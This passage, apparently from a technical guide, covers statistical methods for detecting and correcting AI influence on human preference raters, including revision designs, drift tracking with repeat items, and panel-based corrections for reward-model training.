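| Testing or comparing AI models | First answer, because the AI's leanings could favour models that share them |
| Labelling facts or visible details | Revised answer, if tests on items with known answers show that it is more accurate |
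| Applying the developer's own policy | Whichever answer better matches the designers' judgment on a test sample |
| Learning what people think after hearing objections | Revised answer, if the reveal gave both sides, reported together with the first |

For moral preference labels, the first answer seems the better default. A developer who trains on the revised answers in the example would teach the model that people prefer honesty by 63 to 37, even though most of them preferred the lie before they read an AI's objection.

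### Raters who keep their first answer

Revisions also show who resists influence, and on some questions those people know more. Madirolas and de Polavieja (2015), in *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence*, reanalysed the Zurich experiment in which Lorenz and colleagues showed students one another's estimates. They measured how far each student moved towards the group:

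w = (log of revised estimate − log of first estimate) / (log of group's estimate − log of first estimate)

A student who ignored the group has a w of 0, and one who adopted its estimate has a w of 1. A student who first answered 200, saw a group estimate of 400 and revised to 283 has a w of 0.5. The average w was about 0.53.

Madirolas and de Polavieja then averaged only the first estimates of students with a low w (the resisters). The Swiss-Italian border is 734 km long. The whole crowd's estimate was 302 km, and the resisters' was 714 km. Resisters also did better on three of the other five questions. Selecting students who said they were confident didn't improve the estimates.

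The researchers suggest that people used different methods to estimate the border's length. Someone who pictured a straight line between the two countries would guess about 300 km and have little reason to defend that figure, while someone who remembered how the border winds through the Alps would guess much higher and see no reason to lower their estimate to match the group's. The people who resisted the group's number on one question were mostly not the ones who resisted it on another, which fits this explanation better than general stubbornness.

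The evidence is limited, since it comes from one set of 144 students. Madirolas and de Polavieja tried several ways of selecting resisters. The method that worked for the border question failed for the question about Switzerland's population density, where a different method worked. On two questions, they found no distinct group of resisters. Every question had a true answer, so they could check that resisters were more accurate.

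Nobody can check that for the small lie, and the method has a worse problem when all the raters see the same AI verdict. In the example with 100 raters, the AI disagreed only with the 55 who chose the lie. If the developer kept only the raters who stuck to their choice despite that disagreement, the pool would consist of 35 raters who all prefer the lie. Giving such raters extra weight would have a similar but milder effect, always favouring the side opposed to the AI.

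Showing each rater the best argument against their own first answer removes this imbalance, because raters on both sides then have an argument to resist. A rater who holds out may still be dogmatic, distrustful of AI or too bored to reconsider. If raters got extra pay or more work for resisting, they would also learn never to change their minds, even when they had made a plain mistake. Using resistance to describe opinion is safer, for instance by reporting how many people on each side kept their view after reading the opposing argument.

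### Costs and evasion

The most obvious drawback is the extra time. If a comparison takes a minute, and writing a reason, seeing the AI output and deciding again take another, the budget for 200 single unaided answers pays for only 100 raters who answer twice. A developer who needs only the average unaided opinion could collect the 200 single answers instead, and the margin of error would be about 29% smaller if the raters' errors are independent. Longer tasks may also make private AI use more tempting, particularly when raters have to write reasons.

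Raters who know that AI output is coming may not bother with the first answer. They can click anything, wait for the AI and then adopt its choice, which leaves no independent judgment in either answer. Very fast first answers, vague reasons and frequent revisions are warning signs. Tamber and colleagues showed a dismissible warning to annotators who tried to save an item in under 90 seconds. They also used an AI model to flag weak explanations, and people reviewed the annotators with many flags before removing anyone. Minimum lengths and automatic checks for explanations discourage laziness, but a rater can satisfy both by using a chatbot.

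Private AI use before the first answer defeats the procedure, because the page then records a copied verdict as an unaided one. Screen barriers and supervision are the main defences. The revision rate does not detect this copying and can mislead. In the example, 20 of 100 raters switched to the AI's choice. If a random fifth of the pool had already copied that choice from a chatbot, only 44 of the remaining 80 would have first chosen the lie, and about 16 would have switched. The developer would see fewer revisions and might conclude that the raters had become more independent.

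Raters can also learn an AI's leanings without trying to. After seeing an AI object to small lies in 50 critiques, a rater can predict the next critique and may begin to judge that way before seeing it. Glickman and Sharot observed such a shift in answers that people gave before seeing a biased AI's response. The order of items may also matter. Beck and colleagues cite research in which people who saw a system's strengths before its weaknesses relied on it more and made more errors, so randomising the order for each rater is better.

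Limiting the number of items per person reduces this learning. PrivacyAlign's annotators judged only six items each, but they saw an AI comparison after every one. A stricter option is to collect a rater's first answers for a whole batch before showing any AI output, then have the rater review the same items with it. Guo and colleagues illustrate their method with a 20-item design of this kind. This keeps the AI output from influencing any first answer in a rater's first batch, but raters have to reread the items and will remember the AI output when they start the next batch.

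### Items with no reveal

A developer can give raters a reason to take their first answer seriously by making it final on some items. After a rater locks an answer, the software randomly either shows the AI output and allows a revision or moves on to the next item. If it withholds the output 20% of the time, a rater who clicks carelessly through 100 items will leave about 20 careless final answers, each with a written reason that a reviewer can read. The developer has to tell raters about the rule in advance, because it can't affect their effort if they don't know about it.

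The items on which AI output is withheld have to be chosen at random, because raters could otherwise learn to take missing output as a hint about the AI's opinion. McLaughlin and Spiess propose withholding advice when the algorithm is unsure, but they point out that people can then infer from the missing advice that the case is close.

Raters don't know which items won't be followed by AI output, so their first answers on those items should be similar to their first answers on the others. If the answers differ by more than chance would explain, raters may be able to tell from the software which items are which. But similar answers don't prove that raters are careful, because they may expect AI help on every item and put too little effort into all of them.

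To check for that, the developer can tell raters on a few items that no AI output will follow, then compare their time, reasons and answers with those on ordinary items. To detect learned leanings, the developer needs a separate group of raters, chosen at random, who never see AI output. Suppose both groups initially choose the honest note 45% of the time. If, after 300 items, the raters who see AI critiques choose it in 55% of their first answers while the separate group stays at 45%, the critiques have probably raised the rate by about 10 percentage points. The developer could then retire those raters from moral items sooner or stop showing them critiques.

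## Tracking the diversity of the pool over time

Raters can move towards an AI's views over several months without copying any of its answers. A developer who looks only at this month's labels won't notice, because there is nothing to compare them with. Developers can track the change better by giving the pool the same items at intervals and measuring which way the answers move. Tracking only how much raters disagree can miss it, because disagreement can stay level, or even rise, while the pool moves towards the AI.

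### Measures of variety

The simplest measure is pairwise disagreement, the share of pairs of raters who give different answers to the same item. If a share q of a large pool picks the honest thank-you note, the probability that two randomly chosen raters disagree is 2q(1 − q). This is 0 when everyone agrees and peaks at 0.5 when the pool splits evenly.

Entropy is more useful when raters choose from several answers:

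entropy = −Σ (share giving an answer) × log₂(that share)

The entropy of the pool's answers is 0 bits when raters are unanimous and 1 bit when they split evenly between two answers. Entropy also reflects how the minority divides among the other answers, unlike the size of the majority, which *Your Model is Overconfident, and Other Lies We Tell Ourselves* (2025) treats as the simplest indicator.

Estimates of entropy from few ratings are biased, as *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) points out. If a pool is evenly split between two answers, three raters per item give an average entropy of 0.69 bits and five give 0.83. A developer who went from three raters to five would therefore see measured diversity rise even though nobody's opinion had changed. Measured diversity also depends on the answer scale. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) calculates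 entropy both for five answers, which separate "strong" from "slight" preferences, and for the same answers merged into three. If raters start clicking "slightly better" where they used to click "much better", only the five-answer entropy changes.

Neither measure shows why people disagree. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) notes that high entropy can come from a text that is hard to classify or from legitimate differences of opinion.

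Krippendorff's alpha, a common measure of agreement, corrects for chance:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

It equals 1 when raters agree perfectly and about 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. According to *Sparse Probability of Agreement* (2022), it can also be calculated when some answers are missing, which helps because raters seldom judge every item.

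But alpha depends heavily on the mix of items. Suppose 95% of raters give the majority answer on every draft they check for harm. If half the drafts are harmful, alpha is 0.81. If the developer's models improve and only a tenth of the drafts are harmful, alpha falls to 0.61, even though the raters agree as often as before. *RedactionBench* (2026) calls this the prevalence paradox, and *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement alongside alpha for the same reason.

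A developer can also sort raters' written reasons into types, such as "the friend would be hurt" or "the lie might come out", and count the types. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar, 2026) defines a similar measure for AI models, based on how much of a list of valid answers a model produces. When asked to write about a famous physicist, models named only about 6% of the physicists on the list. Counting types is better than comparing wording, because a chatbot that polishes raters' English makes their sentences alike without changing their reasons. However, the count grows with the number of reasons collected, and raters can invent different reasons for a verdict they all took from the same AI.

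Only the last candidate, the rate at which raters match AI reference labels, relates directly to AI. It rises when raters copy AI answers, but also when a month's items are easy or when the developer switches to a reference model whose labels are closer to people's.

### Demographic variety and clearer instructions

Developers often report a pool's diversity as its mix of ages, countries and genders. Kirsten and colleagues argue that an AI model can represent every group and still leave out most of what the groups know. The argument also applies to raters by analogy.

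Suppose half the pool is young and half is older, and 40% of the young raters and 70% of the older ones prefer the kind lie. If 30% of the answers in each group come from an AI that always picks the honest note, those shares fall to 28% and 49%. The age mix hasn't changed, but the gap between the groups has shrunk from 30 points to 21. A developer with demographic data should therefore track the gaps between groups' answers as well as the size of each group.

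Clearer instructions can also raise agreement, so rising agreement isn't proof of AI influence. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) randomly divided 60 people into three groups, who judged whether the same 200 Twitter posts were hateful. Agreement was 73.9% among people asked for their personal opinion, 72.5% among those given a short definition, and 93.7% among those given detailed guidelines. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), agreement, measured by alpha, rose from 0.018 to 0.454 over three rounds as the researchers refined their guidelines for finding arguments with unstated parts.

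Clearer guidelines can also raise agreement with AI. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) found that clarifying vague coding rules made people agree more with one another and with AI models. A developer who rewrites the guidelines in March can't treat higher agreement with AI labels in April as a sign that raters are copying AI.

*Toward AI epidemiology* (2025) suggests recording the version of the policy in force with each judgment. When the guidelines change, a developer can also keep a random half of the raters on the old version for a few weeks. The difference between the two groups' judgments is the effect of the new wording.

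### Repeat items

School testing has a similar problem. If this year's essays get higher scores, either the pupils have improved or the scorers have become more lenient. *NAEP Item Scoring Process*, from the US government's education statistics agency (NCES), describes how the national school assessment, NAEP, separates the two. Scorers mark pupils' answers from earlier years alongside the current ones, and supervisors check whether the average score on the old answers has shifted. Scorers have to pass this check before they start on the new answers and regularly afterwards.

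Scoring drift in a large assessment programme can be small. Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program*, a testing company's summary of its own research, reports a cumulative effect of under one point on tests with scales spanning hundreds of points. Those scorers had a detailed guide, which raters judging white lies lack.

In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) used a repeat item in a rating task with no right answers. They asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart, and included one human-written idea in both rounds without the participants' knowledge. Its average score rose by 0.44 points on a 10-point scale, which could be chance. Individual scores were so unstable that only a change of more than about 4.4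 points would have been convincing evidence that one person's opinion had changed. A single repeat item therefore reveals little about an individual rater, but averages over many people and items can be precise.

A developer should choose repeat items that divide the pool or that most raters answer differently from the AI, since an item that everyone already answers as the AI does can't show movement towards it. But using the same ratings to select items and to set the baseline can create false drift. Suppose people split evenly on an item, but by luck only 8 of the first 20 raters picked the AI's answer. A developer who selects the item because the pool seemed to disagree with the AI will later see the share rise from 40% to about 50%, although nobody has changed their mind. The developer can prevent this by taking the baseline from a separate set of ratings.

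*Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025) documents a related error in testing. A standard analysis can indicate that scoring has become stricter, become more lenient or stayed the same, depending only on how the testers selected old answers for rescoring.

The items should also appear in random positions among ordinary work. The statistical model in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) allows a rater's severity to depend on the quality of the previous response they scored. A mild white lie may likewise look worse after ten harmless drafts than after ten cruel ones.

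### Measuring the pull towards the AI

Suppose a share p of raters said yes to a repeat item at baseline and a share q says yes now. Let a be the AI's verdict, 1 for yes and 0 for no. The pull towards the AI is the fraction of the distance between the pool and the AI that the pool has covered:

pull = (q − p) / (a − p)

In the thank-you note example, "yes" means the honest note is better. If 40% of raters said yes at baseline, the AI says yes, and 52% of raters say yes now, the pull is (0.52 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.20. The same change would occur if a random fifth of the raters replaced their own answers with the AI's. A negative pull means the pool has moved away from the AI.

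With many items, the developer can find the single pull that best predicts all the movements. The least-squares estimate is

pull = Σ(a − p)(q − p) / Σ(a − p)²

where both sums run over the items. Items on which the pool started far from the AI count most. One that started at 40% when the AI says yes has 144 times the weight of one that started at 95%.

This table applies the formula to four invented items:

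| AI's verdict (a) | Yes at baseline (p) | Yes now (q) | Pull | Disagreement at baseline | Disagreement now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.20 | 0.480 | 0.499 |
| Yes | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.20 | 0.480 | 0.435 |
| No | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.420 | 0.493 |
| No | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.420 | 0.394 |
| All four | | | 0.19 | 0.450 | 0.455 |

On the first item, the pool moved towards the AI and disagreement rose from 0.480 to 0.499, because the AI increased support for a minority view and brought the pool closer to an even split. On the second, the same pull strengthened a majority and disagreement fell to 0.435. Across all four items, disagreement barely changed, so a developer who tracked only disagreement would have missed a pull of 0.19.

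Collecting 100 ratings on each of 50 items, both at baseline and now, would make the estimate fairly precise. As an illustration, if the AI's answer is yes on every item, the baseline share of yes ratings is 40% for half the items and 60% for the other half, and the ratings are independent, the standard error is about 0.02. A pull of 0.05 would then be distinguishable from chance. Ratings in a real pool would be less independent. Each round of 5,000 ratings costs about $2,900 at one minute per rating and $35 an hour.

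The formula tends to overestimate the pull when there are few baseline ratings, because a chance error in p affects both q − p and a − p. If nothing has changed, items that start at 40% will show a false pull of about 0.12 with 5 baseline ratings, but less than 0.01 with 100. The developer can remove most of this bias by splitting the baseline ratings in two and using a different half for each factor in the sums.

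Each moral topic should also include some items the AI answers yes to and some it answers no to. If its answers always favour honesty, a general public shift towards honesty would look like a pull towards the AI's answers.

### What the pull mixes together

A pull of 0.20 doesn't show that a fifth of the raters copied. Several causes can produce it, and each needs its own comparison:

| Possible cause | Comparison | Pattern that would support it |
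|---|---|---|
| Copying during the task | Ratings with and without logged or disclosed AI use | The pull is concentrated where the records show AI use |
| Background exposure | The same raters over time, split by exposure group | Heavy users move further than non-users |
| Real change of opinion | Non-users, and items on which AI models disagree | Non-users move as well, and no particular model predicts the direction |
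| Turnover | Returning raters only | The pull shrinks when the developer leaves out newcomers |

Turnover is the easiest cause to overlook. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied human ratings of an AI system that conducts job interviews. Two reviewers differed by 0.79 standard deviations on batches they both scored. Raw scores stopped rising when the stricter reviewer joined, but scores adjusted for the reviewers showed that the system had improved by 0.53 standard deviations in about five months. The adjustment was possible because the two had scored many of the same batches.

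One new annotator can substantially change a small team's results. In one round of *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), a new annotator found stigma in 66.7% of items, while two returning annotators found it in 30.0% and 24.7%. Agreement fell to 39%.

Suppose half the raters in the thank-you example are new. If 60% of the newcomers choose the honest note and the returning raters have moved only from 40% to 44%, the pool as a whole reaches 52%. The pull is 0.20 for the pool but only 0.07 for the returning raters. The difference may still reflect AI use. The newcomers may prefer honesty because they have used chatbots longer than the people they replaced, in which case turnover has brought background exposure into the pool.

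Following the same raters also improves precision. If only a fifth of them change their answer the second time, the standard error in the 50-item example falls from about 0.02 to 0.012. But long-serving raters see more AI text than the public does, and they may remember the items.

Comparing several AI models helps to separate their influence from a general change of opinion. The developer stores each model's verdicts on the repeat items and estimates how far raters' answers have moved towards each model's. Items on which the models disagree are the useful ones, because each model's users should move towards its answers if it is influencing them. Eight such items give a standard error of about 0.05, so a developer should include more of them than would occur by chance. Nakamura and colleagues found that texts which divide AI models also tend to divide people, so these items are good candidates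 for the repeat set anyway.

Repeat items cover only a small part of the pool's work. Ordinary items change every month, but comparing their human ratings with those from an unchanging AI model can help show whether the raters have changed. Zheng (2026), in *Do Reviewers Still Reward Lexical Complexity?*, compared human reviews of papers submitted to a machine-learning conference between 2018 and 2025 with AI reviews written by one model family within a three-month period in 2025. The link between elaborate vocabulary and human scores fell from 0.142 to −0.015, while the link with AI scores stayed at about 0.08. If changes in the papers affected human and AI scores in the same direction, the human reviewers' taste must have changed.

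In that case people moved away from the AI, perhaps because chatbots had made elaborate prose easy to produce. A developer who copies the method needs a saved copy of the model, since companies update their live models without notice.

### How the tracker can fail

Raters may recognise a repeat item and give the answer they remember, which hides any change of opinion. They may also discuss unusual items in online forums. A developer can test for this with twin items, which pose the same question with different details, such as a bad poem instead of a bad painting. If answers to the twin have changed but answers to the original haven't, memory is a likely reason for the difference.

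Replacing a few items each round limits the damage, as long as old and new items overlap for a while. Pulls measured over successive periods combine by multiplying the fractions that remain after each one, so two pulls of 0.10 make a total of 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19. The developer must also keep the items and the pool's answers out of training data. A new model that had learned those answers would agree with the pool on these items, and the tracker would no longer show where the model's opinions differ from people's.

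A more serious problem is that most developers will collect their baseline after AI has influenced the raters. Suppose 40% of people would have preferred honesty before chatbots, AI raised this to 52% before the first measurement, and the share is now 56.8%. The tracker would measure a pull of 0.10, but the total pull since before chatbots is 0.28.

Developers could reuse moral questions that researchers asked before ChatGPT's release in late 2022 and compare the answers. But models have probably trained on any questions that are public, and the original participants may have differed from today's raters in many ways. Developers could also compare raters with people who don't use AI, though those people still read text written with it. A baseline collected after AI use became widespread still lets a developer measure later change, but not how much AI had already influenced raters.

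Too many false alarms can make a tracker useless. NCES's *t statistics* explains NAEP's rule, which divides the average difference between two sets of scores by its standard error and requires the result to be between −1.5 and 1.5. With many responses, about 15% of comparisons fail this test even though nothing is wrong. That rate is tolerable when a supervisor can investigate quickly, but a developer who checks five measures for eight groups of raters would get about six false alarms every month.

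Raising the cutoff to three standard errors would cut false alarms to about one a year. But with a standard error of 0.02, a true pull of 0.06 would set off the alarm only half the time. It seems better to choose one main measure in advance, such as the pull across all the repeat items, give it a cutoff of two standard errors, and use the other measures only to look for causes. Requiring a second alarm a month later helps less than it appears to, because both results share any errors in the baseline. The developer should compare each month's results with the original baseline as well as with the previous month. An increase in pull of 0.01 a month is too small to notice from one month to the next, but it adds up to 0.11 in a year.

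A measure of diversity can also become less useful once it becomes a target, an instance of Goodhart's law. If 80% of raters choose the same answer on a two-option item and a fifth of the pool starts clicking at random, the majority falls to 74% and pairwise disagreement rises from 0.32 to 0.38. A staffing firm that earned a bonus for disagreement could therefore collect it by hiring careless raters.

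Random clicking can look like a pull towards the AI. It moves every item towards an even split, which is towards the AI's answer on items where most people disagree with the AI and away from it on items where most people agree. Comparing the two kinds of item therefore reveals random clicking. Zhang and colleagues' method for scoring raters is another check, because random answers score near zero, as copied ones do. It is safest not to tie anyone's pay to any diversity measure.

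### After an alarm

When NAEP's scores drift, scoring stops until a trainer and a supervisor have agreed on a plan. They usually discuss more examples with the raters or retrain them. A developer can likewise stop adding new moral labels to the training data while ordinary factual work continues, and then look for the cause in this order:

1. Check whether the guidelines, the rating page, the items or the AI reference labels have changed.
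2. Recalculate the pull for returning raters only.
3. Compare exposure groups, staffing firms, and ratings with and without recorded AI use.
4. Put a second, unused set of items with its own baseline to the pool.

If the guidelines caused the change, the developer only needs to set a new baseline. If the change comes mainly from one staffing firm or from ratings with recorded AI use, the developer can review those ratings and set aside the copied ones.

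NAEP usually brings its scorers back to the earlier standard, which restores accuracy because they have a guide to follow. Doing the same on moral questions would be harmful. Raters who now think the honest note is better have broken no rule, and training them to answer as people did two years ago would replace the AI's influence with the developer's. If non-users' answers have shifted as much as everyone else's, the developer should accept that opinion has probably changed and record a new baseline next to the old one.

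Often the cause will remain unclear. The developer can then test how much it matters by reversing the estimated pull on ordinary items:

estimated share without the pull = (q − pull × a) / (1 − pull)

If 61% of raters prefer the honest version of a new item, the AI prefers it too, and the pull is 0.20, the estimated share without AI influence is about 51%. The calculation assumes that AI caused the whole pull and that it affects every item equally, so it is too rough to produce training labels. The developer can still use it to find majorities that may depend on AI influence and send those items to raters who have done supervised work without AI.

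## Combining a small protected panel with a large ordinary pool

Supervising every rater is expensive, but a developer can supervise a small protected panel and use its answers to correct the ordinary pool's. The panel works without AI, in an office or on live video, and judges a random sample of the pool's items. The average difference between the panel's and the pool's answers on those items estimates the error in the pool's overall result.

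### The correction

The corrected result is

pool's average on all items + average of (panel's answer − pool's answer) on the shared items

Suppose the pool judges 10,000 drafts and finds 62% acceptable. The panel judges 500 of them, chosen at random, and its acceptance rate is 6 percentage points lower than the pool's on the same 500. Subtracting that difference from 62% gives a corrected estimate of 56% for all 10,000 drafts.

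The variance of the corrected result is approximately

S_d²/n + S_p²/N

where n is the number of shared items, N is the number of items the pool judges, S_d is the standard deviation of the panel-minus-pool differences, and S_p is the standard deviation of the pool's answers across items (0.49 here). The standard error is the square root of this variance.

| Estimate | Drafts on which panel and pool differ | S_d | Standard error |
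|---|---|---|---|
| Panel's 500 answers alone | | | 2.2 points |
| Corrected result | about 9% | 0.3 | 1.4 points |
| Corrected result | about 25% | 0.5 | 2.3 points |

If S_d is 0.3, combining the 500 panel answers with the pool gives about the same precision as 1,200 panel answers alone. If S_d is 0.5, adding the pool does not improve precision. The pool's uncorrected 62% has a standard error of 0.5 points, but it is 6 points away from what the panel would say.

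A developer can also give the pool less weight:

panel's average + λ × (pool's average on all items − pool's average on the shared items)

Setting λ to 1 gives the original correction, and setting it to 0 ignores the pool. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, and that a well-chosen λ makes it at least as precise as the trusted answers alone. When panel and pool differ on 25% of drafts, the best λ is about 0.5, which reduces the standard error to 2.0 points.

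*Do We Really Even Need Data?* (2025) traces this approach to double sampling, which Neyman described in 1938. Double sampling takes a cheap measurement on a large sample and an expensive one on a small part of it. The best-known modern version is prediction-powered inference, introduced in 2023, which uses a few human labels to correct a machine's predictions. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) shows that its basic formula is identical to one that survey statisticians published in 1976. In a rater pool, the ordinary pool's ratings take the place of the machine's predictions.

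### Choosing the shared items

Pool raters shouldn't know which items the panel will also judge, or they may take more care over those and make the gap look too small. The shared items should also span the whole rating period. Mozer warns that companies often update AI models without notice, so a gap measured in March may be wrong for June if the raters' chatbots have changed.

Developers also have to aggregate panel and pool answers in the same way before comparing them. If 60% of people would say yes to a draft, a single rater says yes 60% of the time, but a majority of three says yes about 65% of the time. A developer who compared single panel answers with pool majorities would therefore find a gap even if the two groups had identical opinions.

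Comparing two models requires a separate correction for each, because the chatbot that raters consult may favour one of them. Suppose the pool accepts 62% of a new model's drafts and 58% of an old model's, while the panel's acceptance rate is 10 points lower for the new model and 2 points lower for the old one. The corrected figures are 52% and 56%, so the old model is better. Subtracting the average gap of 6 points from both would leave the new model ahead. Mozer proves that collecting more trusted labels doesn't reduce the error caused by applying the average correction to both models.

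The panel can judge some kinds of items more often than others. In *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?*, Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues (2024) asked an AI model to label texts and state its confidence, then collected human labels more often where they expected the AI to be wrong. They divided each correction to the AI's label by the item's chance of selection, so a correction to an item with a 20% chance counted five times. With 500 human labels, this method was as precise as using human labels alone with 30% to 319% more of them, depending on the task. Choosing items at random and trusting every AI label equally did worse, on average, than human labels alone in two of the five tasks.

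A developer could use logged AI use or disagreement within the pool to decide which items the panel sees more often. Suppose the log flags 2,000 of the 10,000 drafts, and the gap is 22 points on those and 2 points on the rest, so the true average is 6 points. If the panel judges 250 flagged and 250 unflagged drafts, and the developer forgets to weight each group by its share of the 10,000 drafts, the estimated gap will be 12 points and the corrected figure will be 50% instead of 56%.

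The correction can still be necessary when agreement is high. In Gligorić and colleagues' tests, the AI agreed with people most closely on headlines about global warming, but using its labels alone reversed the estimated link between words such as "proven" and the headline's stance.

### Dividing the budget

For a fixed budget, the variance formula gives the most precise result when

panel items / pool items = (S_d / S_p) × √(c_pool / c_panel)

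where c_pool and c_panel are the costs of one judgment by the pool and by the panel. The panel should judge more items when its answers differ unpredictably from the pool's, and fewer when it is expensive.

If S_d is 0.3 and a panel judgment costs 20 times as much as a pool judgment, the ratio is about 0.14, or one panel item for every seven pool items. The 10,000 pool judgments and 500 panel judgments in the example would then cost as much as 20,000 pool judgments. Spending the same money on about 5,300 pool judgments and 730 panel judgments would reduce the standard error from 1.4 points to 1.3. Spending all of it on the panel would buy 1,000 judgments and give a standard error of 1.6 points.

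With these numbers, the panel alone can be the better purchase unless a panel judgment costs roughly four to six times as much as a pool judgment, depending on how the calculation treats the overlap between the two sets of items. A supervisor who watches one rater at a time and earns the same wage only doubles the cost, so a developer who wants only an average should hire just the panel. But most developers need thousands of labels for training anyway, so they have already paid for the pool.

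In that case, *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) shows how many panel judgments to add for a given N. In the example, the panel would have to judge about 1,180 drafts to reach a standard error of 1 point.

The developer has to estimate S_d before using either calculation. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) derives a similar budget rule and suggests collecting both kinds of rating on the first 200 items. In the paper's best-known test, which estimated how often one chatbot beats another, choosing items selectively reached a given precision for about 40% of the usual cost. However, both raters in that test were AI models, and the differences between a human panel and a human pool will probably be less predictable.

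### Training a reward model

Correcting an average leaves the individual labels unchanged. In the example with S_d at 0.3, the panel would reject about 770 drafts that the pool accepts and accept about 170 that the pool rejects. The developer can identify only the 47 or so of these disagreements that fall among the shared items. A reward model trained on the pool's 10,000 labels would learn from all the other disputed labels.

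Adding the panel's labels to the training data does little, because 500 labels have little influence among 10,000. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, apply the correction to the training loss instead, a number that measures how badly a model fits the labels:

average loss on the pool's labels + average of (loss with the panel's label − loss with the pool's label) on the shared items

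They tested this by training a model to write positive film reviews. They flipped 40% of the preference labels, then restored the right label for a random 20% of the pairs. Training on this mixture produced a model that beat its starting version 84% of the time. The corrected loss raised this to 93%, close to the 96% from training on entirely correct labels. However, the flips were random and an AI model supplied the "human" preferences, so the test didn't include a consistent moral leaning.

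A full correction also has a limit. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, prove that when training removes all of the cheap labels' bias, the noise in each update generally can't fall below a floor set by the number of trusted labels. Adding cheap labels doesn't lower the floor. Their method therefore leaves in some of the bias when that reduces the total error. Each training step uses

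(1 − a − b) × U₁ + a × U₂ + b × U₃

where U₁ is the update suggested by the cheap labels on the shared items, U₂ the update suggested by the trusted labels on the same items, and U₃ the update suggested by the cheap labels on other items. The remaining bias is (1 − a) times the cheap labels' bias, so a = 1 removes all of it and a = 0.8 leaves a fifth. The method adjusts a and b during training.

Frankel and colleagues trained reward models with trusted labels on 5% of the comparisons and labels from another model on the rest. This table gives the share of new comparisons that each reward model judged correctly:

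| Cheap labels' agreement with trusted ones | Trusted labels only | Simple mixture | Full correction | Partial correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | 66% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
| 74% | 66% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
| 66% | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
| 50% | 66% | 55% | 66% | 71% |

Mixing in poor labels was worse than discarding them. The partial correction did best in every row. Its lead in the last row is odd, because labels from an untrained model contain no information about preferences. Some of the improvement may come from other details of the training.

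For moral labels, a partial correction seems the wrong choice even if it raises accuracy. The remaining bias may be the AI leaning that the developer hired the panel to remove, and a small leaning on every item can change the majority on many close items. A developer can more easily accept some bias in exchange for accuracy when the labels are about facts or clarity.

Training also requires measuring the gap between the panel's and the pool's ratings separately for each topic. If the pool rates small lies too high and blunt criticism too low, the two errors may cancel out in the average, but the reward model still learns both. A few hundred panel items can cover only a few topics well, so the panel should concentrate on those where a wrong preference would do the most harm.

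The developer should keep some panel answers out of training. A reward model trained on the panel's verdicts will match them unusually well, so the gap on those items will look too small. *Model-assisted estimation with a training subsample* (2026) analyses this dependence in survey statistics. The same problem arises if a developer drops the pool raters who disagree with the panel and then measures the gap on the same items used to decide whom to drop.

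### Where the measures conflict

A ban on AI discourages raters from disclosing that they used it. Splitting the raters into two groups avoids most of this problem, because supervision enforces the ban on the panel, while raters in the pool can disclose AI use without penalty. The developer doesn't need every pool rater to be honest, since the gap between the two groups' ratings also includes the effect of hidden copying. Velutharambath and colleagues point out that warnings may also suggest AI use to people who hadn't thought of it.

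Detection works better when raters don't know how it works, but a person who loses work needs to know why. This conflict is common. Of the 44 researchers in Velutharambath and colleagues' survey who had seen AI use, 38.6% rejected submissions, the same share blocked workers, and 15.9% withheld payment, often on the basis of signs that can't prove AI use. With a panel, the developer can correct the result without accusing anyone. It can still keep the list of shared items secret, as long as nobody loses pay for disagreeing with the panel. If it removes a rater for other reasons, it should tell them the evidence, even if that makes the check easier to avoid later.

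Supervision also makes it harder to recruit a varied panel. Fixed hours in an office exclude many people who care for children, live far from a city or have a disability that makes travel hard. Live video reaches more of them, but they need a quiet room and must be willing to be watched. Losing these people matters more in the panel, because it affects the correction that the developer applies to everyone. In an ordinary pool, it affects only their share of the answers.

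Showing raters AI output after they give a first answer is useful in the pool but risky in the panel, because panel members could learn which answers the AI tends to give. For the same reason, panel members shouldn't work on other tasks that show them AI verdicts.

### Choosing a design for the task

The best comparison group depends on whether people can judge the work well without AI:

| Task | Comparison group | AI use in the pool | Correction |
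|---|---|---|---|
| Factual checking | People with primary sources and enough time, plus items with known answers | Allowed and logged | Towards the checked answers |
| Moral judgment | Many people recruited to match the public, giving unaided judgments | Discouraged for verdicts, with disclosure free of penalty | In full, by topic and by model |
| Work too hard to judge unaided | Items with planted flaws, and experts who check specific claims | Expected, with different tools for different groups | Never towards unaided guesses |

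For factual checking, keeping AI out matters less than getting the answer right. Answers from memory are a poor standard for comparison, so panel members should look things up in original documents. If pool raters with AI already match the panel's answers, the developer can reduce the panel to an occasional check.

For a moral question such as the thank-you note, the panel's unaided judgments are themselves the target, at least when the developer wants to know what people think without AI help. A developer who values views tested against objections can also ask a second group, which first reads arguments from both sides, and report its answers separately.

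The correction can make the estimate less accurate when people can't judge the work without AI. Suppose 30% of 1,000 long computer programs contain a serious flaw. Pool raters with AI help find flaws in 27% of the programs, and an unaided panel finds them in 15%. The correction would move the estimate from 27% to 15%, much further from the true 30%.

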